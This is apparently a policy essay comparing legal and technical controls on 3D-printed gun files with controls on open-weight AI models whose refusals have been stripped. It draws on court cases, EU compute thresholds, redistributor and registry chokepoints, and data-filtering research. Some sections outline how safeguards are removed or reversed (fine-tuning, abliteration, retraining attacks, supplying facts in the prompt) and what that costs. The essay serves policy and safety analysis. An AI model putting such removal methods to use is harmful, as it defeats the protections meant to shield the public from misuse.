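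New Jersey's law remains in force while Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court's docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), shows that the state first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on November 25 at the Court's request. By early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. Even if it does, it may not settle the speech question, since Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) opens with a dispute over whether Texas or New Jersey was the right place to hear the lawsuit.

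Holladay's amended complaint, filed 11 weeks after the ruling, includes the kind of detail that Defense Distributed left out. He calls his files "digital sculptures" and stresses that they contain no printer commands, which a user has to generate with other software. His main example is a pistol frame marked "Cereal Number 1" and decorated with hearts and an anime-style portrait of Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor, who opposes homemade guns.

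A court could well accept that the portrait is political satire, but it is less clear why that should protect the working pistol frame underneath, when Holladay could publish a picture of it instead. Two arguments in his complaint also conflict. Adams wants the unpublished file to fix his broken gun, and the more this supports a right to repair guns, the more the file looks like a tool rather than speech.

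### Model weights as speech

A court that applied Krause's questions to a model with its safeguards removed would probably find the weights more functional than a professor's encryption code, since no human wrote them or can read them. The producer's written description of the model would still be ordinary speech, and a law restricting the weights could exempt it.

Some producers could give a decent account of what their altered models communicate and to whom. Researchers share such models to study how refusal works, and the court in *Corley* treated even code meant for machines as speech when one programmer was communicating with another. A researcher who publishes a model with its safeguards removed and explains what she learned could give that account more easily than a hobbyist who ran one command and uploaded the result.

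The government would face a different problem, free speech, which gun files raise to a lesser degree. A gun file helps make a gun, which isn't speech, while a language model produces text, most of which would be lawful to write, publish and read. A ban on models that answer certain questions could look like an attempt to suppress the answers, and American judges are strictest with laws that single out speech for its content. Krause observes that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware aren't automatically unconstitutional, so a narrow law about models built to attack computers might survive. But a general-purpose stripped model will write murder scenes and recipes as well as ransomware, and a legislature can't ban only the part that writes ransomware.

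Even if weights count as speech, governments can sometimes restrict them. In *Corley*, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows a restriction aimed at something other than the message if it serves a substantial public interest and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to. The First Amendment also restrains only governments, so Hugging Face could delete every stripped model without violating it.

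### Countries that punish possession of gun files

Other countries have been much more willing to criminalize gun files. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Firearms Act has banned unauthorized possession of digital blueprints for making guns since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Since December 2023, Canada's Criminal Code has made it a crime to possess or distribute such files for the purpose of making or trafficking guns, with a maximum sentence of 10 years. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and prosecutors have used it against extremists who had gun manuals.

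Canadian prosecutors have to prove what the defendant meant to do with the file, which protects a journalist or a curious student but makes the law harder to use. Prosecutors in New South Wales generally don't have to prove this, so they can act before anyone has bought a printer. This is an advantage because in about a third of the known far-right incidents with printed guns or their files, the people involved had only the files. Under a law that covered only finished guns, the police might have had to wait until someone made one.

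These laws probably depend on luck to deter people, because police can't see what is on a private computer until they search it, and they usually do so because they already suspect the owner of something else. The chance of punishment for quietly downloading a file must therefore be tiny, however long the maximum sentence. Police in Australia have still recovered Urutaus, even though the final files came out nine years after New South Wales passed its law. That doesn't prove the law failed, because nobody knows how many more people would have downloaded the files without it.

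A similar ban on possessing stripped models would have the same detection problem and would catch more people with good reasons for having the file. Security testers, many academics and researchers who train scam detectors would need exemptions. A purpose requirement like Canada's would solve most of that problem. But someone who keeps a model to commit fraud may already be guilty of preparing a fraud, so the new offense might add little.

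### Laws that reach people who publish stripped models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, but it leaves out nearly everyone who produces stripped models. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the person can't find out how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the Act's most powerful class.

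A rough calculation suggests that removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the threshold. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. If a developer trained a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A volunteer who fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is 500,000 times that amount, and even the fallback figure is about 70,000 times as large. Abliteration normally takes even less computation than fine-tuning.

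The threshold sensibly spares hospitals and small businesses the paperwork of a large developer when they adapt a model. But it is based on how much computing the person modifying the model used, and removing safeguards takes very little. The Commission could lower the threshold enough to cover safeguard removal, but it would then cover almost every harmless fine-tune too. Lowering it would also achieve little, because the duties on providers of ordinary models mostly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and none requires a model to refuse anything. Only providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks.

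American rules on AI developers have a similar gap. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which no hobbyist could afford.

Britain has taken a different approach for one kind of harm. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, creates an offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offense has no computing threshold, so a volunteer who spent ten minutes adapting a model would be as liable as a company. Liability depends on what the maker designed or adapted the tool to do. An image model trained on abuse material clearly qualifies. A language model altered only to stop refusing requests usually doesn't, because its maker didn't adapt it to produce images. Removing the safeguards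 from a general-purpose image model is a less clear case, and a prosecutor would probably need evidence of purpose, such as advertising, messages or training data.

General criminal law can also apply to a producer, mostly depending on what he knows or intends. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article, including a computer program or data, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it for that use. Its Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool believing that it is likely to be used in an offense. In the United States, War on the Rocks points out that delivering a gun design file can support a charge of giving material support to terrorists, if prosecutors can show the required knowledge and US jurisdiction. The same would presumably apply to somebody who sent a model with its safeguards removed to a group he knew to be terrorists.

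Most producers never get that close to a crime. They upload a model to a public page, call it "uncensored" and don't learn who downloads it. A producer who advertises a model for attacks creates evidence against himself, but he can avoid that by choosing a neutral name. The company whose model he altered might also sue him for breaking its license, if the license forbids harmful uses. But many popular open-weight models, including much of the Qwen and Mistral families, have licenses that allow almost any alteration, so their developers would have no such claim.

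A legislature that wanted to close the gap could borrow from California's gun law, which covers people who recklessly facilitate unlicensed gun-making. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it doesn't require knowing any particular criminal. But California's law was easy to define because unlicensed gun-making is a single kind of act. A model stripped of its safeguards might contribute to fraud, harassment or hacking, or to nothing illegal at all. A law against recklessly facilitating all these crimes would put many people who publish ordinary software at risk of prosecution, and they would depend on prosecutors to leave them alone.

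### Martyrs and empty threats

The fame of Duygu and Wilson is not much evidence for the claim, often made by people who think prosecution is useless, that prosecuting people for publishing files only creates martyrs. Duygu's admirers do regard him as a martyr, but German police had released him before he died, so his reputation is better evidence of the effect of a mysterious death than of a conviction. Wilson's arrest in 2018 was on a charge unrelated to guns.

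The rival claim, that authorities have rarely tried deterrence, fits the American record better. The State Department relied on export rules and then settled. New Jersey's dispute with Defense Distributed has lasted eight years, but the court case is the company's challenge to the law, not a criminal trial. California waited about three years after restricting gun code before it sued the Gatalog, and it sought money and a court order. Celentano had a hundred guns, and the Brazilian suspects allegedly made and sold guns. None of these cases shows what would happen if a government regularly imprisoned people only for publishing designs. Britain and Australia come closer, but their laws mainly catch people who hold files, and the most productive designers can live elsewhere.

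Most publishers who faced legal threats stopped or cut back, which suggests that such threats do more than provoke defiance. Defense Distributed withdrew files in 2013 and again in 2018, and now obeys New Jersey's law while fighting it in court. Holladay says he has stopped releasing anything new. These publishers have real names, companies and addresses, so they have something to lose. Duygu, who worked under a pseudonym, ignored a much harsher law.

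Sympathizers sometimes make up for those who give in to legal threats. When a judge blocked the files in 2018, activists spread copies within hours. But copying a finished file takes a few minutes, while replacing Holladay requires another gun designer willing to risk a lawsuit, so legal threats should slow new designs more than they remove old ones. Testing this would require counting new releases across the movement before and after California's suit, including those by designers the suit doesn't name.

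Deterrence would work differently for stripped models, because the automated tool has made producing a new one almost as easy as copying one. A credible legal threat would probably deter many occasional producers, but, as with a ban by a host, one producer who carried on could supply everyone else. Losing the few large redistributors would hurt the community more. At least one of them, the student in Cyprus, would be easy to find, but it isn't obvious what he could be charged with at present.

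The people who write and maintain the stripping tools are the hardest to replace, so deterring them would slow production the most, at least whenever the tools needed repair. But because a tool is source code that a person wrote and other programmers can read, discuss and improve, its developer would have a much stronger free-speech claim in an American court than anyone who used it to make a model.

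## Control of parts, tools and services instead of files

Governments can also regulate the parts, tools and services people need to use the files, instead of the files themselves. A part, tool or service is a point of control if many users need it, few suppliers provide it, and users cannot cheaply replace it. Restricting something that few users need won't affect the other users. Regulators can't supervise thousands of suppliers, and users will switch to a substitute if it is cheap.

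Some people will work harder than others to get a substitute. A man who has planned a murder for months will put in a weekend of work that would discourage a teenager who wants a gun to show his friends. A restriction can therefore stop most users but not the most dangerous ones. It can also stop working when somebody invents a substitute. Germany's control of gun barrels was a serious obstacle to home builders until Duygu's group designed a gun that didn't need a factory-made barrel.

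### Parts kits before and after the 2022 rule

In 2021, parts kits passed all three tests. Most people who wanted a ghost gun used a kit, and one company, Polymer80, accounted for more than 88 percent of the identifiable ghost guns police recovered at American crime scenes between 2017 and 2021, according to The Trace (2024). Many kits took less than 30 minutes to assemble, whereas printing a frame takes hours, and the builder first has to buy a printer and learn to use it.

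In August 2022 the ATF began treating nearly complete kits as firearms. Sellers now needed a federal license and had to put serial numbers on the parts, keep sales records and run background checks. Anyone who could legally own a gun could still buy a kit and finish it at home. California and other states passed their own restrictions, and Newsday reports that lawsuits and state bans pushed Polymer80 out of business in 2024.

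Police in many cities recovered fewer ghost guns the year after the rule took effect:

| City | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% |
| Baltimore | 516 | 347 | −33% |
| Washington | 500 | 407 | −19% |
| New York | 436 | 400 | −8% |
| Oakland | 354 | 305 | −14% |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 | −13% |
| Boston | 104 | 86 | −17% |
| Newark | 64 | 39 | −39% |
| Hartford | 58 | 37 | −36% |
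| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 | −61% |
| All ten | 2,885 | 2,363 | −18% |

The Trace got the figures for Philadelphia, Baltimore and New York from the police. The other seven come from a brief in which 20 cities asked the Supreme Court to uphold the rule, and a city where recoveries had risen would have had little reason to mention the increase. Chicago is a counterexample. Chicago Tribune (2025) found that the city's police have recovered about 400 ghost guns in each of the last few years, even though a state law against them took effect in 2022.

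The national figures are also less impressive than the table. Smoking Gun, a site that monitors the gun industry, gives the ATF's total for 2022 and 2023 as 54,722. Police recovered 27,490 of those guns in 2023, which leaves 27,232 for 2022, so recoveries rose by just under 1 percent. According to The Trace (2025), that was the smallest rise in seven years. It came after recoveries had multiplied many times over. Nationally, the rule coincided with the end of rapid growth, but not with a fall in recoveries.

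A delay was to be expected because trafficked guns can take up to about three years to get from a sale to a crime scene, according to research that ProPublica cites. Kits sold just before the rule could have kept turning up until 2025. Some sellers also ignored the rule. The Trace checked 12 online retailers known for selling kits and found that at least four were still offering them.

California provides the best evidence that the restrictions reduced recoveries. Its police recovered over 23 percent fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021, while recoveries of ordinary guns with serial numbers had stayed roughly level since 2019. A general drop in crime or police activity should have reduced both. But the decline began in 2022, when the federal rule was in force for only about four months, so state law and the lawsuits probably caused much of it. The California Attorney General's complaint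 against the Gatalog gives an average of over 11,000 recoveries a year from 2021 through 2025. That figure counts auto-sears, a kind of conversion device, as well as ghost guns, so it can appear to show no decline even if ghost gun recoveries fell.

Everytown found that recoveries of guns made from Polymer80 kits dropped 43 percent between 2022 and 2024, while printed guns became more common in the cities that count them. Some people who would once have bought a kit surely printed a frame instead, but most apparently didn't. Police in New York City had seized 304 ghost guns of all kinds by August 10 in 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 in 2026, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). The police say they are still seeing more printed guns. If so, seizures of other ghost guns must have fallen by even more than the total. The increase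 from 168 to 199 could mean that printing is starting to make up for the decline, or it could be chance.

The rule seems to have burdened lawful owners fairly little. In *Privately made firearm in the US*, Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026) estimated from a national survey in December 2024 that 2.9 million American adults owned about 10.1 million homemade guns, 34 percent built from kits and 16 percent printed. Of owners who had acquired their latest one within two years, 67 percent had gone through a background check, compared with 45 percent of those who had acquired theirs earlier. The share with serial numbers rose from 54 to 69 percent, but the survey reached only 40 recent buyers, so that difference could be chance. Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to test the rule's effect.

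David Pucino of Giffords argues that when kit sales collapsed, the people who stopped buying must have wanted to avoid the law, since a hobbyist could have accepted a serial number and gone on building. But in the survey, more than half of the people with homemade guns own at least six guns, which suggests collecting more than trafficking. The roughly 93,000 ghost guns that police recovered between 2017 and 2023 are less than 1 percent of the estimated stock, though that estimate may be too high. The survey question covered any gun "put together from parts," so some owners may have counted guns built around an ordinary factory-made receiver. Traffickers are also unlikely to fill in surveys. Hobbyists could easily have owned most of the kits while traffickers supplied most of the homemade guns used in crimes.

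The Supreme Court upheld the federal rule in 2025 by seven votes to two, but decided only that Congress had given the ATF the power to regulate some kits and unfinished parts. In August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, found key sections of the rule unconstitutional. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), the ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise and equipment, to decide whether somebody can "readily" finish a part. O'Connor thought this left people unsure when a piece of plastic becomes a gun. He also found a violation of the Second Amendment, because private gun-making was common in early America. The government had cited colonial laws on barrel testing and gunpowder storage, but he said those were meant to prevent accidents.

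O'Connor's order protects only Defense Distributed, including its build kit and unfinished frames, and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The exception could grow considerably if joining is easy. The order concerns only the federal rule, and fifteen states and the District of Columbia had their own rules by late 2024. If Defense Distributed can sell kits without checks, buyers in the other states will again have a convenient supplier. If the order survives an appeal, researchers could compare recoveries in states with and without their own rules, which would test kit regulation better than the figures from 2022 and 2023.

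### Printers and milling machines

No company sells finished printed guns the way Polymer80 sold kits, so some legislators want to regulate the printers. On May 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York law that will ban the sale of 3D printers without technology that blocks the printing of gun frames and receivers. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) reports an exemption for buyers with state and federal gun-industry licenses. The technology doesn't exist yet in the form the law requires. A panel of experts will write standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and rejects close matches. According to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), the requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the panel finds the technology isn't feasible. California's legislature has considered a similar bill.

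Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg said New York's new law could be "a complete game changer" (ABC7 New York, *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). An employee of Physna, which makes shape-recognition software, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that searching by geometry is mature technology. *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws* (Stevenson, 2026) calls reliable blocking basically impossible because people who want to print a gun have countless ways around it. The chairman of the Association of 3D Printing says "it's not going to work," although the association supports the legislation.

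These people are partly talking about different things. Software can probably recognize a well-known frame that nobody has tried to disguise, but stopping someone who changes the design to fool the software is much harder. Photocopiers can refuse to copy banknotes partly because central banks print a recognizable pattern on them, and gun designers won't add one to their designs. They would also need to fool the software only once, because everyone else could then download the altered file.

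Nobody can print a gun without a printer, and regulators could probably reach the companies that sell the popular brands. But a blocked printer would be easy to replace with an unblocked one, because over 3 million 3D printers already exist, up from about 30,000 in 2012, and New Yorkers can buy one in another state. The law would therefore take effect slowly, as old printers wore out, and would mostly affect people who didn't know or care enough to find an unblocked machine. Some of them are teenagers who might otherwise print a gun on a family printer, so the benefit isn't negligible.

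The software would block some lawful users' jobs and reduce their privacy. Suppose people in New York print a million objects, including 100 gun parts, and the software catches 90 of those parts but wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless objects. It would then stop about 1,000 harmless jobs. These figures are invented, but because nearly everything people print is harmless, even a very accurate program would mostly block objects like brackets and toys. Making it stricter to catch disguised designs would block more harmless jobs. The software would also have to inspect every design, including those for a company's unreleased products.

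California has had more success against a milling machine that cuts metal parts automatically. Defense Distributed sold one called the Ghost Gunner and challenged a California law against it, but dropped the case in late 2022 after a federal judge broadly rejected its argument. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that San Diego County later accused the company of selling much the same machine under a new name, the Coast Runner. On April 3, 2025, a state court temporarily barred sales in California of the Coast Runner and any substantially similar machine, according to Giffords Law Center. Because the order covers similar machines, changing the name again would be less useful. The order can't do much about ordinary milling machines, though, because workshops need them, and a skilled person can also use them to make gun parts.

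### The suit against Polymaker

On October 5, 2026, San Diego County sued Polymaker, a large maker of filament, the plastic fed into a 3D printer. *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (Sharp, 2026) reports that the county sued with help from Giffords. The Tom's Hardware headline names the state of California as the plaintiff, but its article explains that the county's lawyers filed the case on behalf of "the People of the State of California," a form that lets a local office enforce state law.

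Filament would be a poor point of control because people need it to print anything, not only guns, and a customer who can't buy one brand can buy another. San Diego County's suit against the filament maker Polymaker objects to the company's marketing. The county accuses Polymaker of developing gun-themed products, sponsoring people who make gun-printing videos and posts, and giving technical advice on using its plastic for guns. In its complaint, quoted in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026), the county says that filament has many lawful uses and that the suit "does not seek to ban the sale of filament in California."

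Sponsorship and advice may help recruit newcomers, so a win for the county could have some effect even if filament sales didn't fall. But the reports contain only weak evidence of harm. The suit cites spools of Polymaker's filament that police found in the workshop of a 16-year-old they suspected of planning a school shooting. That doesn't show that Polymaker's marketing influenced him, and he could have used almost any other brand.

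Edwards, a gun-rights commentator, thinks the county is punishing Polymaker for speech about a lawful product. He says the complaint never alleges that the company aimed its marketing specifically at California, although it does accuse the company of seeking to profit from illegal gun-making there. His stronger objection is to California's definition of a "firearm precursor part," which includes articles that a company markets for use as a gun frame. The state has already applied it to a solid block of aluminum sold by the makers of the Ghost Gunner. Under this definition, whether a spool of plastic is a regulated gun part could depend on how the seller markets it. That protects hobbyists who buy ordinary filament, but a filament company might stop answering any question about strength or heat resistance in case the customer plans to print a gun.

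### The case for and against closing large redistributors

Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies of stripped models, so they look at first like this trade's equivalent of Polymer80. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain. Application developers mostly use compressed models, so a model that nobody has compressed is hardly available to them. The largest account uses a semi-automated process and has about 3,000 public discussions in which people request models. A host could watch three accounts much more easily than the 1,055 producers.

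The kit figures also show that convenience matters, since many people who could have printed a frame apparently didn't when kits became harder to buy. If users of stripped models are equally unwilling to do extra work, closing the big accounts could reduce use even though anyone can download the original and compress it.

The opposing argument is that other volunteers could do the same job with almost no resources. Replacing Polymer80 would have taken a factory, stock and a willingness to break federal law, while a replacement redistributor needs only free software and an account. About a quarter of the producers also compress models already. The three largest accounts made 4,205 copies in a little over two years. The other 1,008 or so redistributors made 3,959, or about four each, and could replace the output of the three largest if each compressed about four more models over the same period.

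10a Labs weakens its own case for acting on redistributors. It argues that deleting an original achieves little because other people have copies, but deleting a redistributor's copies also achieves little while the originals remain. Acting on both at once would be more effective, but the host would then have to look for stripped models in general, and redistributors would no longer be a special target.

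The large redistributors are probably convenient but replaceable, at least for popular models. They matter more for obscure models and in the first days after a release, when users might otherwise have to wait for someone else to compress the new model. A host could easily test this by closing one large account, picking 200 of the stripped models that the account had compressed, and checking after a month how many had new copies. If most did, further closures would mainly inconvenience the volunteers.

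Closing some accounts would hurt lawful users much more than closing others. Stripped models make up 80 percent of the largest account's output, so closing it would remove comparatively few ordinary models. The third-largest account has converted more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted 364 of them as stripped copies. The firm gives the stripped share as 6 percent, but those two counts imply about 1.4 percent. At either percentage, closing the account would delete thousands of harmless files. The fourth-largest is a community of about 4,000 members that adapts models for Apple computers, and more than half of its output is ordinary models. Hosts should therefore delete the stripped files from accounts like the last two and leave the accounts open, even though this takes longer.

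### Registries, code hosts and payment companies

Ollama is a better candidate for control than any redistributor. It appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found, and no other registry is nearly as prominent in the firm's account. If Ollama removed the family of stripped models behind 30 percent of those applications, many of them would fail for new users until their developers edited a line or two. Some would do so the same day, but others have presumably abandoned their projects.

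A programmer can easily bypass a registry by downloading a model directly, as some applications already tell users to do. For a novice the extra steps are a minor obstacle, but application building grew faster when Ollama made them unnecessary. If Ollama removed models whose safeguards have been stripped, ordinary users would lose little, because it could keep offering the unmodified versions. Security testers and researchers who need the stripped models can generally install them themselves. Registries are therefore one of the more promising places to act, although removal would not stop people with technical skill.

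GitHub is a weaker point of control. It hosts most of the applications, but a program is a small file that its author can repost elsewhere in minutes, and other users had already made about 1,800 copies of the projects in 10a Labs' collection. GitHub could reasonably remove the nine dedicated malware generators, which have few innocent users. The 257 cybersecurity tools are harder to judge, because a tool that finds weaknesses in a network also helps the people defending it. GitHub would need to review each one to avoid removing defenders' tools.

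Payment companies can put strong pressure on any business that needs to accept cards. Their pressure led Civitai to ban models of real people, which years of complaints from victims had apparently failed to do. They could also put pressure on companies that sell access to stripped models. But most stripped models are free, and volunteers who earn nothing have no payments to lose. Criminal services can ask for cryptocurrency. Legal businesses would therefore be the most exposed, including those that sell adult fiction or synthetic training data for scam detectors. A card company also has little incentive to distinguish them from criminal services, since it loses almost nothing by dropping a small customer. If governments want certain services closed, a law with a right of appeal would be fairer than private pressure on card companies.

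### Checks on customers of companies that run models

Most stripped models fit on a home computer, so their users do not need a company to run them. The largest do not fit, and for those, hosting companies may be a point of control. Few individuals own a machine that could run a stripped model the size of Kimi K3, but anyone with a credit card can use a model that a company hosts. These companies may be the closest thing in AI to the gun barrel in German law, because controlling them would restrict the most capable models without affecting most users of small ones.

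One proposal is for companies that run models to confirm the identity of any customer whose use of stripped models exceeds a certain volume, and to ask what the model is for. Customers below that volume would stay as anonymous as the company normally allows. Banks do something similar with large or unusual transfers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require American cloud computing providers to verify the identities of foreign customers.

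Checks would help investigators even if they rarely stopped a customer from signing up. Police usually have no provider to ask about a model that someone runs at home, but a company could record which customer used which model. A security firm could identify itself easily, and the company wouldn't have to read the firm's conversations. The rule would be harder on people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a journalist investigating a violent group, though most of them would never reach the threshold.

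The threshold is hard to set. A fraudster who generated 100,000 scam messages of 300 tokens each would use 30 million tokens. A small law firm could use as many by running 600 contracts of 50,000 tokens each through a model. At Venice.ai's price for its stripped model, 20 cents per million input tokens, reading those contracts would cost six dollars. A limit low enough to catch the fraudster would also catch many ordinary businesses. The rule is more workable if it applies only to stripped models, because the law firm can avoid the check by using an unmodified model, which will read contracts just as well.

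Usage volume is also a poor way to detect the worst crimes. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need to ask only a few hundred questions, far fewer than a customer-service chatbot handles in a day. If a model stripped of its safeguards could give such help, a company should either check every customer or not offer the model. Few lawful users would lose much, since the model would be new and the people with a professional need for it are relatively easy to identify.

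A customer can also rent bare machines and load a stripped model himself. The provider may know how much computing he buys but not which model he runs, and inspecting the machines would intrude on every hospital and bank that rents from it. A rule could cover large rentals too, but it would burden thousands of businesses that have never used a stripped model. Foreign companies could take the remaining customers unless their governments adopted similar rules. For the next few years, the expense and skill needed to run the largest models this way will probably stop most fraudsters, but a well-funded criminal group could manage it.

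## Safeguards built in before a model is released

Hosts, registries and companies that run models can act only after a developer has published the weights. Until then, the developer can change the model, delay its release or keep it private, and that decision affects every copy that anyone later downloads.

### Volunteers' dependence on developers

Printed guns don't go through a stage before release when a company can build in safeguards, because hobbyists design the guns themselves. No company could have stopped the FGC-9 by withholding something. The closest thing to a developer's safeguard was Ryan Smith's refusal to write instructions for an automatic version of the Urutau, which at most delayed that version.

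Volunteers who remove safeguards from models can't replace a developer so easily, although a research team can train a small model from scratch. For *Deep Ignorance*, a study of safeguards, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual formula, that takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations per model, which would cost about $110,000 if a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $7 an hour.

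Enthusiasts could raise that much, but they would get a poor model. O'Brien and colleagues say their own model can't compete with other open models of similar size. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $3.5 million on the same assumptions, excluding staff and failed runs. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far beyond what any hobbyist could train. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes a significantly larger successor that needs more of Nvidia's advanced chips, which will put it even further out of reach.

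Because so few organizations can train these models, all of them could conceivably show restraint. Suppose five companies could each release an open model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 90 percent chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold it is 59 percent. With a thousand equally cautious gun designers, the chance would be practically zero. Real companies don't decide independently, since one may release a model because a rival has. But a government can negotiate with five companies in a way it can't with a thousand pseudonymous hobbyists.

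### Models that refuse and models that don't know

A model may give no help with a biological weapon because its developer trained it to refuse, or because it never learned the relevant biology. An ordinary user might not notice the difference. Someone who removes the model's safeguards will, because a model that was only trained to refuse then gives a competent answer, while one that never learned the biology answers the question but gives nothing useful.

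Developers have mostly relied on training a finished model to decline requests or to suppress what it knows. One family of methods, called "unlearning," is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can reverse it by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples, so the knowledge was probably still in the model. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay largely intact.

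Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so training meant to resist tampering can only make removing them more work.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by filtering its training data. They used another AI model to list terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, 8.42 percent of those in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restore those it classified as harmless. The filtering took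 less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models with questions about harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the standard test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone and added a version without answer choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably drop.

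The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods had withstood. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking," a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. A hospital that adapted a model for its own use could therefore undo that safeguard by accident.

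Ten thousand steps of retraining is less protection than it sounds, because the attack took about 17 hours on two chips and cost roughly $240 at $7 per chip-hour. The researchers admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle is finding good material to retrain on. The documents and test questions they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

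The expense of retraining would stop nearly every producer of stripped models, but one capable producer could retrain the model and share it with everyone else. The expense is therefore a better barrier against volunteers acting for fun than against a government or a rich group that wants the ability for itself. Those groups have little reason to publish what they make, which helps a bit.

The experiment also covered only one subject and fairly weak models that had no training as chatbots. Larger models might learn the same material from fewer documents, so a filter would have to catch more of them. Casper and colleagues cite another team that tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and found it ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one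 attempt worked and another didn't.

### When the user supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but none of the defenses held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

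This is a real weakness, especially now that models routinely search the web, but it may be smaller than the test suggests. The researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary, so a person with the summary hardly needed the model. They similarly point out that a would-be attacker can search the web without an AI. The questions didn't test the more worrying case, in which a model explains a difficult paper to somebody who couldn't follow it alone. The same weakness is useful to a vaccine researcher, who can give a filtered model the papers she is working on.

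Filtering seems to work for specialized knowledge but not for general behavior. Models trained without toxic text can still produce insults, and O'Brien and colleagues found that they don't consistently resist retraining better than ordinary models. Filtering is even less suited to preventing fraud, because a scam letter relies on persuasive writing and a plausible story, which any useful model must be able to produce. Filtering could therefore make stripped models less useful for biological weapons while doing almost nothing to prevent the crimes people are most likely to commit with them. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

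### The release of Kimi K3

A developer with a finished model can also test how well its safeguards resist removal. It could run the volunteers' automated tool on the model, measure what the stripped version can do, and publish the result without the method. The test would be inexpensive, and it would show hosts and governments how dangerous the model is likely to be in practice, instead of how well the intact version refuses requests. Publishing a bad result might attract people who want a dangerous model, but volunteers would probably strip a popular model within days anyway. A good result is harder to interpret, because the developer may have chosen a weak attack or somebody may later find a better one. Outsiders should therefore run the test, or at least check it.

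Staged release gives outsiders time to test a model before its weights are public. The developer offers the model through its own service for a while and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Kimi K3 went through a short version of this. Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

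Testers found that K3 was the best open model at hacking but well behind the best closed ones. It scored 32 percent on a test of developing attacks on Chrome's software, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, scored 24 percent. In 41 tasks, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models managed it in an average of 20. In a simulated company network with no active defenders, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to see the most those models could do, but they didn't have to remove K3's own safeguards, which didn't interfere with the tests.

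Moonshot published K3's weights as planned, under a license that the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive. Such a license may influence a company with lawyers, but a pseudonymous volunteer can ignore it. Publishing the weights was defensible if the closed models already gave attackers more help, but the public versions of those models have safeguards that K3 lacks.

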